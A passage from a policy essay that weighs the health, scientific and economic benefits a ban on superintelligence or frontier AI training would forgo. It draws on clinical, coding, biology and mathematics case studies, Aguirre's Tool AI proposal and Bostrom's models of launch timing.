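A ban could stop people using existing models and delay better general models that still fall short of superintelligence. Both of these losses would be spillover. A ban would also deprive people of whatever superintelligence itself might bring, but going without superintelligence is the purpose of the ban, so its supporters have already accepted that loss.

| Policy | Existing models | Next improvements | Superintelligence |
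| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ban with a clear, strict definition | People keep them | Continue as before | Nobody may build it while the ban lasts |
| The Sanders and Casar bill | People probably keep them, unless the clause on precursors applies | The pause holds up large training runs, and companies later need a charter | Nobody may ever build it |
| The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | People keep them | Stop above 10^24 FLOP, unless the technical body authorises the training | Nobody may build it until governments lift the ban |

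Most of what Piper and Amodei hope for is in the last column. Piper imagines AI researchers who are significantly superhuman. Amodei imagines the equivalent of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. Both descriptions meet the strict definition of superintelligence or come very close to it. The argument about daily deaths is therefore mainly an argument against any ban on superintelligence, even a perfectly worded one that had no effect on other AI work.

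The argument has some force against a general slowdown. An AI only as good as an ordinary biologist would not be superintelligent, but developers could run many copies of it. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, puts the number of life-science researchers in the United States at more than 500,000, so a million copies might roughly triple the workforce. The ban Scher and his co-authors propose would probably stop developers from building such a model, because an AI that could do a biologist's job could probably do AI research too.

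Better general models might also protect people from dangers that other AI creates. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* gives the example of AI that could design deadly viruses but also vaccines against them, perhaps even a universal vaccine. Whether a universal vaccine counts as spillover depends on how capable an AI would need to be to design one, which nobody knows yet.

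### General models in clinics

There is fairly good evidence from medicine of what people would lose if they could no longer use existing models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied an assistant that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the assistant across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

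That is a large effect for a cheap tool, and it came from a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. But patients did not report feeling significantly better afterwards, and OpenAI helped run the study.

Patients who consult a chatbot on their own may benefit less. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. Chatbot users left out important details or did not recognise the right answer among several suggestions.

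So these models could have been much more useful without getting any better at medicine. Designers could have the chatbot ask better questions, and a ban on larger training runs wouldn't prevent that. But newer models may also be better at getting the facts from a confused patient, and if so, delaying the next improvements would delay that benefit too.

ITIF's *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* also claims that AI is improving diagnosis in underserved communities. It urges governments to pay more attention to adoption, infrastructure and modernising institutions, and they could do all of that during a pause. Some other medical successes that opponents of a ban cite are weaker evidence about general models. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, for instance, mentions new antibiotics for drug-resistant infections, but specialised systems have done much of that work,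 as AlphaFold did for protein structures.

### More code than finished software

Programming is probably the field where general models have spread furthest, and it doesn't have to wait for lab experiments or clinical trials. Even there, much of the gain doesn't reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before.

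Programmers still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use the result. If a model made coding faster again and nothing else changed, releases would probably rise by less than they did the first time. The rise in coding activity therefore seems to overstate the value of the next improvement. But later models may take over reviewing and testing too, and releases could then catch up.

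### Anthropic's enzyme system

Biology offers a more direct test of Amodei's forecast, because his own company, Anthropic, has tried to speed up biological research. On 23 September 2026 it announced the first result from a research group it had formed that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that the discovery needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes, and companies now base medicines on it.

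Anthropic used about 950 software agents running on Claude to search a database of DNA sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search took 21 hours. Hindustan Times reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for closer study, a job that would take an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent flagged short repeating pieces of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

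Anthropic calls the enzyme system ART, and nobody knows yet what it does. Early experiments suggest that it may be programmable, as CRISPR is, but other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims to be the first to recognize the wider system around it, including the repeats and a second protein of unknown function. A Stanford team independently described a comparable system.

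Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and other material on these systems to his private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had worked on the system for four years, and includes a denial from Anthropic. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He thinks the information could somehow have reached the model, but considers it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more and gave more direction than its announcement suggests.

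The dispute affects how much anyone would have lost if Claude had arrived later. If Mestre is right, the public would have learned of the discovery when he published it, even without Anthropic's agents, so delaying those agents would have made people wait perhaps a few months longer. But Mestre also says he used Claude extensively in his research. This is some evidence that existing models are useful to biologists, although it does not show how much longer he would have needed without one.

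Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is good at searching large amounts of material for something rare, and can follow many unproductive leads quickly if experts direct it. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real shift, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. But he says most of the work is in turning an "interesting pattern" into "useful knowledge".

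### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics gives the clearest view of what the next improvements might add, because researchers don't need a laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can already buy. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

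OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents proofs from the previous model, Astra. The jump from ten advances to 372 families in such a short time suggests that one step in capability can matter a great deal, but OpenAI may have tried far more problems the second time, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting Astra results used earlier ideas without citing them properly.

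Mathematicians have not finished checking the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI revised another 14.

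Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have one. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) puts it at 162 of 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The two percentages probably differ because one counts results and the other counts manuscripts, since 42% of 372 results is about 156, close to 162. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, roughly half of the results had appeared without full verification, which fits the higher figure better.

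Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would better show how reliable the model is.

Even a Lean proof needs some human checking. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in its code, but a person has to confirm that this is the statement the paper claims to prove. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues later found that the Lean version did not match the accompanying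 paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

Other claims look weaker. In late October OpenAI announced results on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but did not publish the 1,147-page manuscript until November. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post from Columbia's mathematics department, dismisses the announcement as a publicity stunt and finds few of the new ideas the problem needs.

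If most of the 372 families turn out to be correct, a pause that began a year earlier would have delayed a lot of good mathematics. The loss to people outside the field is much harder to estimate. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's growing mathematical ability could speed up medicine and engineering. Another October claim, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, might lead to such benefits. Computer scientists have long assumed that some problems are too hard for any algorithm to solve quickly, and Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains that if they are wrong, better algorithms could exist in fields such as computational biology. For biologists to benefit, experts would first have to confirm the proof, and someone would then have to find an algorithm that is fast enough to be useful and solves a problem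 biologists have.

### How a delay in AI becomes a delay in treatment

A year's delay in AI capability does not usually delay a medical treatment by a full year. Suppose that the research behind a treatment will take several more years at today's pace. Let L be the share of that time that goes into laboratory work that AI cannot speed up, and suppose that better AI would make everything else r times as fast. If the AI arrives a year late, researchers spend that year working at the old pace, and the treatment arrives

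(1 − L)(1 − 1/r)

years later than it would have done. The table uses an r of 10 and assumes at least five years of research at today's pace.

| Share of research time that AI cannot shorten (L) | Overall speed of research with the AI | Effect of a one-year delay in AI | Effect of a five-year delay in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 times today's | Treatment 10.8 months later | 4.5 years later |
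| Half | 1.8 times | 5.4 months later | 2.25 years later |
| Nine-tenths | 1.1 times | 1.1 months later | 5.4 months later |

The first row corresponds to Amodei's forecast. Even if he is right about the compressed century, a year's delay makes each treatment about 11 months late, not ten years. The effect is smaller for treatments that are nearly ready. If researchers would finish a treatment in two years without AI, even an endless delay could set it back by no more than the time AI would have saved, which is at most 1.8 years when r is 10.

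Niko McCarty, who writes for Asimov Press, gives good reasons to think L is large. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so researchers cannot follow its whole course in one person in a reasonable time. Synthesising one human gene costs several hundred dollars, and the price of DNA synthesis has not fallen since 2020.

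Many experiments also cannot be skipped. Biologists often have to put a plant gene into a bacterium to find out whether it will produce a working protein. Researchers in one London laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining their experiment. An AI that only read the data might never have suggested checking the gasket.

CRISPR took 36 years to go from discovery to an approved medicine. Scientists first noticed the repeats in 1987 and turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. If ART turns out to be a useful gene editor, Claude's 21-hour search will have saved weeks or months at the start of a process that may take decades. The search could still prove very valuable if nobody else would have looked, since it took scientists a long time to realise what the CRISPR repeats were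 for.

### Clinical trials and unused treatments

Slow clinical trials make patients wait longer for any benefit from AI, but if slower AI progress delays research, new drugs still arrive later by the same amount unless drugs are already waiting to enter trials. If trials take eight years with or without better AI, a drug that leaves the laboratory five months late reaches patients five months late. Critics of Piper's argument sometimes overlook this and suggest that delaying AI hardly matters to patients because trials are so slow.

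The delay may do much less harm where there is already a backlog. Suppose doctors can test two drugs a year for some disease and already have ten candidates. A year without new candidates would not slow their testing. Patients would still lose something if AI would have supplied better candidates, because most drugs that enter human trials fail.

The number of lives at stake depends on the length of the delay and how many deaths the treatment can prevent. For example, if a hypothetical treatment would prevent 1% of the 150,000 daily deaths, a delay of 5.4 months would lead to about 250,000 additional deaths, and a delay of 1.1 months to about 50,000. These numbers are far below the 55 million deaths a year that the daily figure seems to imply, but they are large even on pessimistic assumptions about AI, and a supporter of a slowdown has to weigh them against the risk avoided.

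Preventing some of those 55 million deaths requires little new research. Cheap and effective treatments already exist for many of the diseases that kill children in poor countries, but families cannot afford them or live too far from a clinic. More capable AI would help these children only if it lowered the cost of delivering care or made poor countries richer. It might do both, but governments and charities could also save many of them now with existing medicines.

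### Whether better models could speed up the slow steps

People who think a delay would be very harmful can reply that L is not fixed. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments. If they succeed, biologists could test ideas in minutes instead of weeks. Better AI models might also plan trials and recruit patients more efficiently, help factories make drugs faster, or predict side effects so reliably that regulators would accept shorter trials. In the table, reducing L from nine-tenths to a half makes the loss from a year's delay five times as large.

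The Covid-19 vaccines show that people can shorten some of the slow steps. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, although vaccines normally take many years. Nearly all of those eleven months went on testing and manufacturing, which supports the view that design is rarely what delays new medicines. But money and political will made testing much faster than it had been for earlier vaccines, without help from advanced AI.

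McCarty thinks a virtual cell will first need far better data from real cells. AI could speed up the work, but he doesn't think a lack of computation is holding it back. He suggests cheaper DNA and faster-growing bacteria, such as a salt marsh species that divides every 9.4 minutes instead of the usual 20. Laboratories could pursue both during a pause in AI training, and both would make AI more useful once the pause ended.

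Robots are the other obvious way to reduce L. Anthropic is investing in hardware that would let its agents operate physical devices safely. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. If he is right, delaying general models by a year or two would set medicine back relatively little for now, and more once robots were good enough for the models to use.

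Supporters of a slowdown need to apply these limits consistently. If AI cannot speed up medicine because cells grow slowly, slow cells should also hinder a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen. A terrorist doesn't need to show that a product is safe or get a regulator's approval, so some biological dangers could plausibly arrive before the corresponding treatments. But this difference applies much more to trials than to laboratory work, which terrorists and medical researchers would both have to do.

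## Whether narrow AI can supply the same benefits

Many supporters of a ban argue that narrow AI can supply most of what people want from AI, so the loss would be small even if general models stopped improving. They deny that medicine has to wait for better general models, an assumption behind most estimates of how long a ban would delay treatments.

### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs FLI, makes the fullest case for this view in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sorts AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine all three.

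| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes |
| A self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes |
| An "oracle" that answers hard questions but takes no action | No | Yes | Yes |
| A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability | Yes | Yes | No |
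| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre wants governments to ban AGI as well as superintelligence. He defines AGI as a system that has all three properties at or above the level of the best humans. He uses the term "Tool AI" for the controllable systems that would still be allowed.

Aguirre would initially limit the computation behind any model's output to 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a system runs to 10^20 operations a second. He roughly estimates that this speed takes 100,000 H100 chips. The first limit is a thousand times the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement. It was also higher than anyone had used for training when he wrote, so developers could have gone on improving general models for some time. Aguirre admits that a limit would have to be quite low to prevent AGI, so he also relies on liability. Developers of a system with all three properties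 would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove them at fault. Systems that lacked one of the properties could qualify for the usual liability rules. He hopes that companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it safe.

Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" under this plan. Existing models have many uses that nobody has tried yet, and some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already narrow. Designers could also build systems that are partly general and partly narrow, for example by using half of a computing budget for general training and half for a few specialised skills. Amodei imagines millions of AI geniuses, but Aguirre would rather give good tools to existing scientists. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he doesn't estimate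 how much longer.

He expects AI tools to be better for workers than AGI. In *Engineering the future*, an online chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators. They find that automating more parts of people's jobs raises productivity and wages up to a point. After that, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse, because AI replaces the workers completely.

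The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that anyone knows how to build superintelligence, but he too thinks that people could slow the leading companies without losing much. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he points out that the systems that win at games, predict protein structures and drive cars have "very little to do with" large language models. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore affect only one part of AI research.

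One reader made the same point in reply to Kelsey Piper's article about the lives that faster AI might save. If the danger comes from language models, while medicine, robotics and self-driving cars use other kinds of AI, people can be cautious about language models without delaying those fields. But the reader conceded that a language model might one day automate medical research, which is what Piper was hoping for. The reply therefore applies to the medical AI that existed when she wrote, but largely not to the future AI her argument was about.

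### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. Its designers trained it on structures that biologists had measured and shared over decades, and on related protein sequences from other species. It contains no general-purpose model. Its predictions were often accurate enough to use in place of a measurement, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

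According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put AlphaFold at about 2 × 10^20. MIRI's draft requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP. Even if the estimate for AlphaFold is 20 times too low, it would still be under that limit. None of the bans discussed so far would have stopped Google DeepMind from training it.

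Halicin, a possible antibiotic, is another success for narrow AI. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a molecule would kill bacteria, then used it to search large collections of compounds. This method doesn't need a general model either.

Few problems in biology have as much good data as protein structure. A narrow model needs thousands of examples of the right answer, and for many diseases nobody has them. A researcher who knows a protein's shape also still doesn't know whether blocking that protein would help a patient.

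Some narrow models also take a lot of compute to train. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. That is just over the limit in MIRI's draft, so a successor trained with as much compute would need an exemption, which the draft allows for medical technology. Aguirre's limit would allow almost a thousand times as much compute.

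### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills untreated patients within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

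A program called PandaOmics ranked possible targets by combining measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from research papers, grant applications and clinical trials. To test it, the company trained its models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies turned to later. PandaOmics ranked TNIK first for fibrosis. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in the protein. The first molecules bound to TNIK strongly, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them.

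PandaOmics includes generative pretrained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, so Newport's description doesn't quite fit this case. It's unclear how much these models contributed, because the scores that ranked TNIK first came mostly from tissue data and protein networks. But Insilico had applied for a patent on the molecule before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so designing it can't have required anything like today's near-frontier models.

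The evidence that rentosertib works is promising but thin. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account, reports a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could breathe out after breathing in fully.

| Group | Patients | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | 10.9 to 185.9 |
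| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to 75.6 |

The difference between these groups is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% interval for the difference of −11 to 248 mL, so the drug may have had no effect. One placebo patient's readings before treatment differed by more than 600 mL. In a group of 17, an error of that size in one patient moves the average by 35 mL. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review, calls the 98.4 mL a significant improvement "versus placebo", but that figure is the change from the patients' starting point.

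Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for preclinical development, but the review notes that this figure is self-reported. *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of two and a half to four years, so the AI may have saved one to two and a half years.

A larger trial is now under way. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics will take part, and the main test is whether the drug slows the yearly loss of lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September and quoted the lead investigator's estimate that approval would take three to four years from the start of the trial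 "under favorable conditions".

A ban on frontier training would not affect this drug, because the AI's work on it is finished. It would probably have little effect on Insilico's next few drugs either, since the company could keep using the same programs. Better general models might search the literature more thoroughly and suggest better targets, and a ban would delay that improvement.

### Self-driving cars

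Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Aguirre would not impose extra liability on them because they do only one thing.

Aguirre notes that relatively small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but that making them reliable enough for the road takes extensive knowledge of the world, which makes driving a less narrow task than it sounds. A driver has to understand a police officer who waves traffic through a red light, or recognise that a ball rolling into the street may have a child behind it. The system needs general knowledge to handle such cases because engineers can't collect thousands of examples of every unusual event on the road.

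General models are one possible source of this knowledge. In 2024, researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini. If designs like this become standard, better general models could make cars safer, and a ban would delay part of that improvement. But the companies could still use today's general models, and every mile their cars drive adds to their data. MIRI's draft also allows exemptions for self-driving cars. A ban would leave existing services alone but might slow their spread to places with worse weather or more chaotic traffic.

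### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist, a research assistant, could not exist without a general model. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and several software agents built on Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise each other's proposals and improve the best ones. On 19 May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it had published the research in *Nature* and was opening the system to individual scientists.

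*AI Co-Scientist* reports that Google's team asked its AI system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five of its 30 highest-ranked proposals to test, and three of those killed leukaemia cells. In a similar search for drugs against liver fibrosis, experts chose three of 15 proposals, and two worked in the laboratory. The system also proposed an explanation of how microbes become resistant to antibiotics. Human researchers had already reached and tested the same explanation but had not published it.

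These results show that the system can suggest ideas worth testing, but not that it finds treatments, because many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish never help a patient. Experts also chose which proposals to test, so the success rate partly reflects their judgment. Robin, a similar system, has suggested a drug for eye disease. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) describes the evidence for both Robin and Co-Scientist as preliminary laboratory experiments.

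Under a ban on frontier training, scientists could go on using Co-Scientist with the Gemini models that Google has already trained. Improving it would be harder, because Google could no longer simply replace the underlying model with a better one. The research limits in MIRI's draft might also restrict work on how the system's agents are organised, since a better way of organising agents for biology might also make them better at everything else.

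### How general and narrow systems depend on each other

General models are taking over some work that once needed specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, with two systems built for mathematics. A year later it reached the gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini, its general model. Something similar is happening in the search for drug targets. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists AI systems that help with each step of research, including one that links findings from the literature and proposes mechanisms, which it compares to the specialised tool PandaOmics. If general models become the best tools for this kind of work, companies will have less reason to maintain specialised alternatives, and a ban on improving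 general models will mean losing more of the benefits.

General models have started to use AlphaFold rather than replace it. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a bundle that connects software agents to more than 30 databases and tools for biology, including AlphaFold's database of predicted structures. General models seem to replace narrow ones mainly in work that consists of reading and reasoning in words. They make narrow tools easier to use when the task is to predict a quantity from specialised data. A ban would then leave biologists with the narrow tools but a less capable general model to run them than they would otherwise have had.

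Narrow and general AI also share staff, money and methods. Google DeepMind makes both AlphaFold and Gemini, and its founders set it up to build AGI. AlphaFold relies heavily on attention, a technique that became central to AI through the transformer, which was designed to translate text. If a law had forbidden research on better language models in 2016, AlphaFold might have come later or worked less well. This objection applies more to bans that restrict research, as MIRI's draft does, than to limits on training alone.

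Aguirre expects limits on large models to help narrow ones, because companies would put their money and engineers into smaller, more specialised systems. That is plausible in the first few years, when a ban would free many engineers and chips for other work. Over a longer period, investors who had paid for the chance of AGI might leave. MIRI's draft would also stop the design of better AI chips, and narrow tools run on the same chips.

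Aguirre himself says that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and he thinks it may be hard to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily make autonomous. His oracle might therefore become AGI if a user connected it to the right software. To permit the oracle, a regulator would have to trust people not to do this or control who may use it.

### Narrow tools that are dangerous

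A narrow AI can still help kill a great many people. Aguirre suggests that an AI with expertise in virology should face stricter regulation than its generality would call for, even if it doesn't act on its own. Another reader of Piper's article wrote that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would already threaten civilisation.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on narrow AI to supply the cures. A model that designs a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells has learned some of what it would need to design a harmful one. Limits on computation are a poor way to control this risk, because biological models are often small. To address this, a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data that was a thousand times lower than the one for other models. If a government banned models above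 such a threshold, it would stop some of the tools most valuable to medicine.

Most narrow medical tools, such as programs that find tumours in X-rays, are of no use to someone making a pathogen. Narrow tools that design viruses, proteins and toxins can also provide benefits without superintelligence, but they can still be misused. Governments would have to regulate these tools separately, for instance by restricting who can use them and by screening orders for DNA.

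### Building on the models that exist

Supporters of a ban can reply to several of these objections that people would keep the general models they already have. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who guesses that GPT-4 and the Claude model of the time would be enough to power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything larger. Developers could still adapt existing models to particular jobs, connect them to better tools and fit them into workplaces. Kenyan clinicians made fewer errors with an assistant built on GPT-4o, which is some evidence that a model can stay useful long after better ones appear.

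But later models have done things that Webb's models could not. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, clinics could probably still have built such assistants, but Anthropic's enzyme search and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts would not exist. As with penicillin, nobody would have noticed the loss. Webb may still be right about economic growth, which depends heavily on how quickly businesses learn to use a technology.

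How much developers could build on existing models would depend on how well governments could inspect the use of AI chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that governments would have to make sure nobody was using the chips to develop more capable AI, and that better ways of checking would allow more activities to continue. For example, a hospital could keep the chips that run its chatbot if inspectors could tell the chatbot from a secret training run. If they couldn't, a cautious government might restrict both uses.

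Aguirre favours combining several limited components into one system that people can monitor, and he accepts that the whole could be highly general and capable. The better developers become at combining existing models, the closer the result comes to what he wants to prohibit, even if nobody trains a larger model. If supporters count on unlimited improvement from existing models, they can't also claim that stopping large training runs keeps people safe.

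### Which benefits separate

Narrow AI can most easily supply the same benefit as general AI when people can state the task exactly, have plenty of examples and can check the answer. It substitutes poorly when the hard part is deciding what to work on or coping with a situation that nobody foresaw.

| Benefit | What people would have without further frontier training |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting protein structures and screening molecules | Nearly everything, though the largest biological models might need exemptions |
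| Designing drugs for a chosen target | Most of it, with slower improvement in choosing targets |
| Self-driving cars | Existing services, with perhaps slower progress on rare situations |
| Assistants for doctors, programmers and scientists | Roughly today's level of ability, with better tools and wider use |
| AI that does most of a scientist's job unaided | Little or none of it |

Aguirre's claim that people could have almost everything they want is therefore fairly convincing for the first three rows and doubtful for the fourth. It fails for the last row, which matters most to Piper and Amodei. An AI that can choose its own research problems, plan the experiments and learn from the failures has to be general, capable and largely autonomous, so it would combine all the properties Aguirre wants to keep apart. How much people would lose without such an AI depends on whether human scientists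 with narrow tools would reach the same cures a few years or many decades later.

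## Weighing lives lost to delay against risk avoided

If more people die because AI is delayed, supporters of a delay have to say how much risk it must remove to be worthwhile. Most of the relevant models deal with superintelligence itself, and their results vary enormously. In one, building superintelligence would lengthen the average life even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone, while in another a 1% chance is far too high to justify building it.

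### Building superintelligence now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks some opponents' comparison to Russian roulette is misleading, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without superintelligence, most of them within a few decades. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

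Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If people have the same chance m of dying every year, they can expect to live another 1/m years. He puts the average remaining life of people alive today at 40 years, which makes m 2.5%. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People alive today could then expect to live another 1,400 years.

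Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. Life might also become better as well as longer. If q is the quality of a year of life, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after superintelligence, launching is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The table applies this formula to several cases.

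| Remaining years after a successful launch | Quality of life afterwards | Launching beats never launching if the risk is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 | Same as now | 97% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good | 99% |
| 60 | Same as now | 33% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 67% |
| 41 | Same as now | 2.4% |

The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumption that people would live 35 times as long. Under the same formula, a technology that added only one year to the average remaining life would justify a risk of 2.4%. Bostrom has also said that he meant the formula to show only when average life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds other considerations later.

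### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after researchers have made it safer. Bostrom supposes that the probability of catastrophe starts at p and falls by a fixed percentage each year. Unlike Gan's model of when a pause is worthwhile, his model includes deaths from ordinary causes during the wait.

Suppose that the risk is 50% and safety research reduces it by 5% a year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by about 2.5 percentage points for everyone. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, and each of them loses a 50% chance of a very long life, which costs about 1.25 points on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile. But as the risk falls, another year removes less of it, while the people who die in that year lose a better chance. The two effects balance when the risk reaches

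(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.051 for a fall of 5% a year. The table gives the results for five rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
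| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

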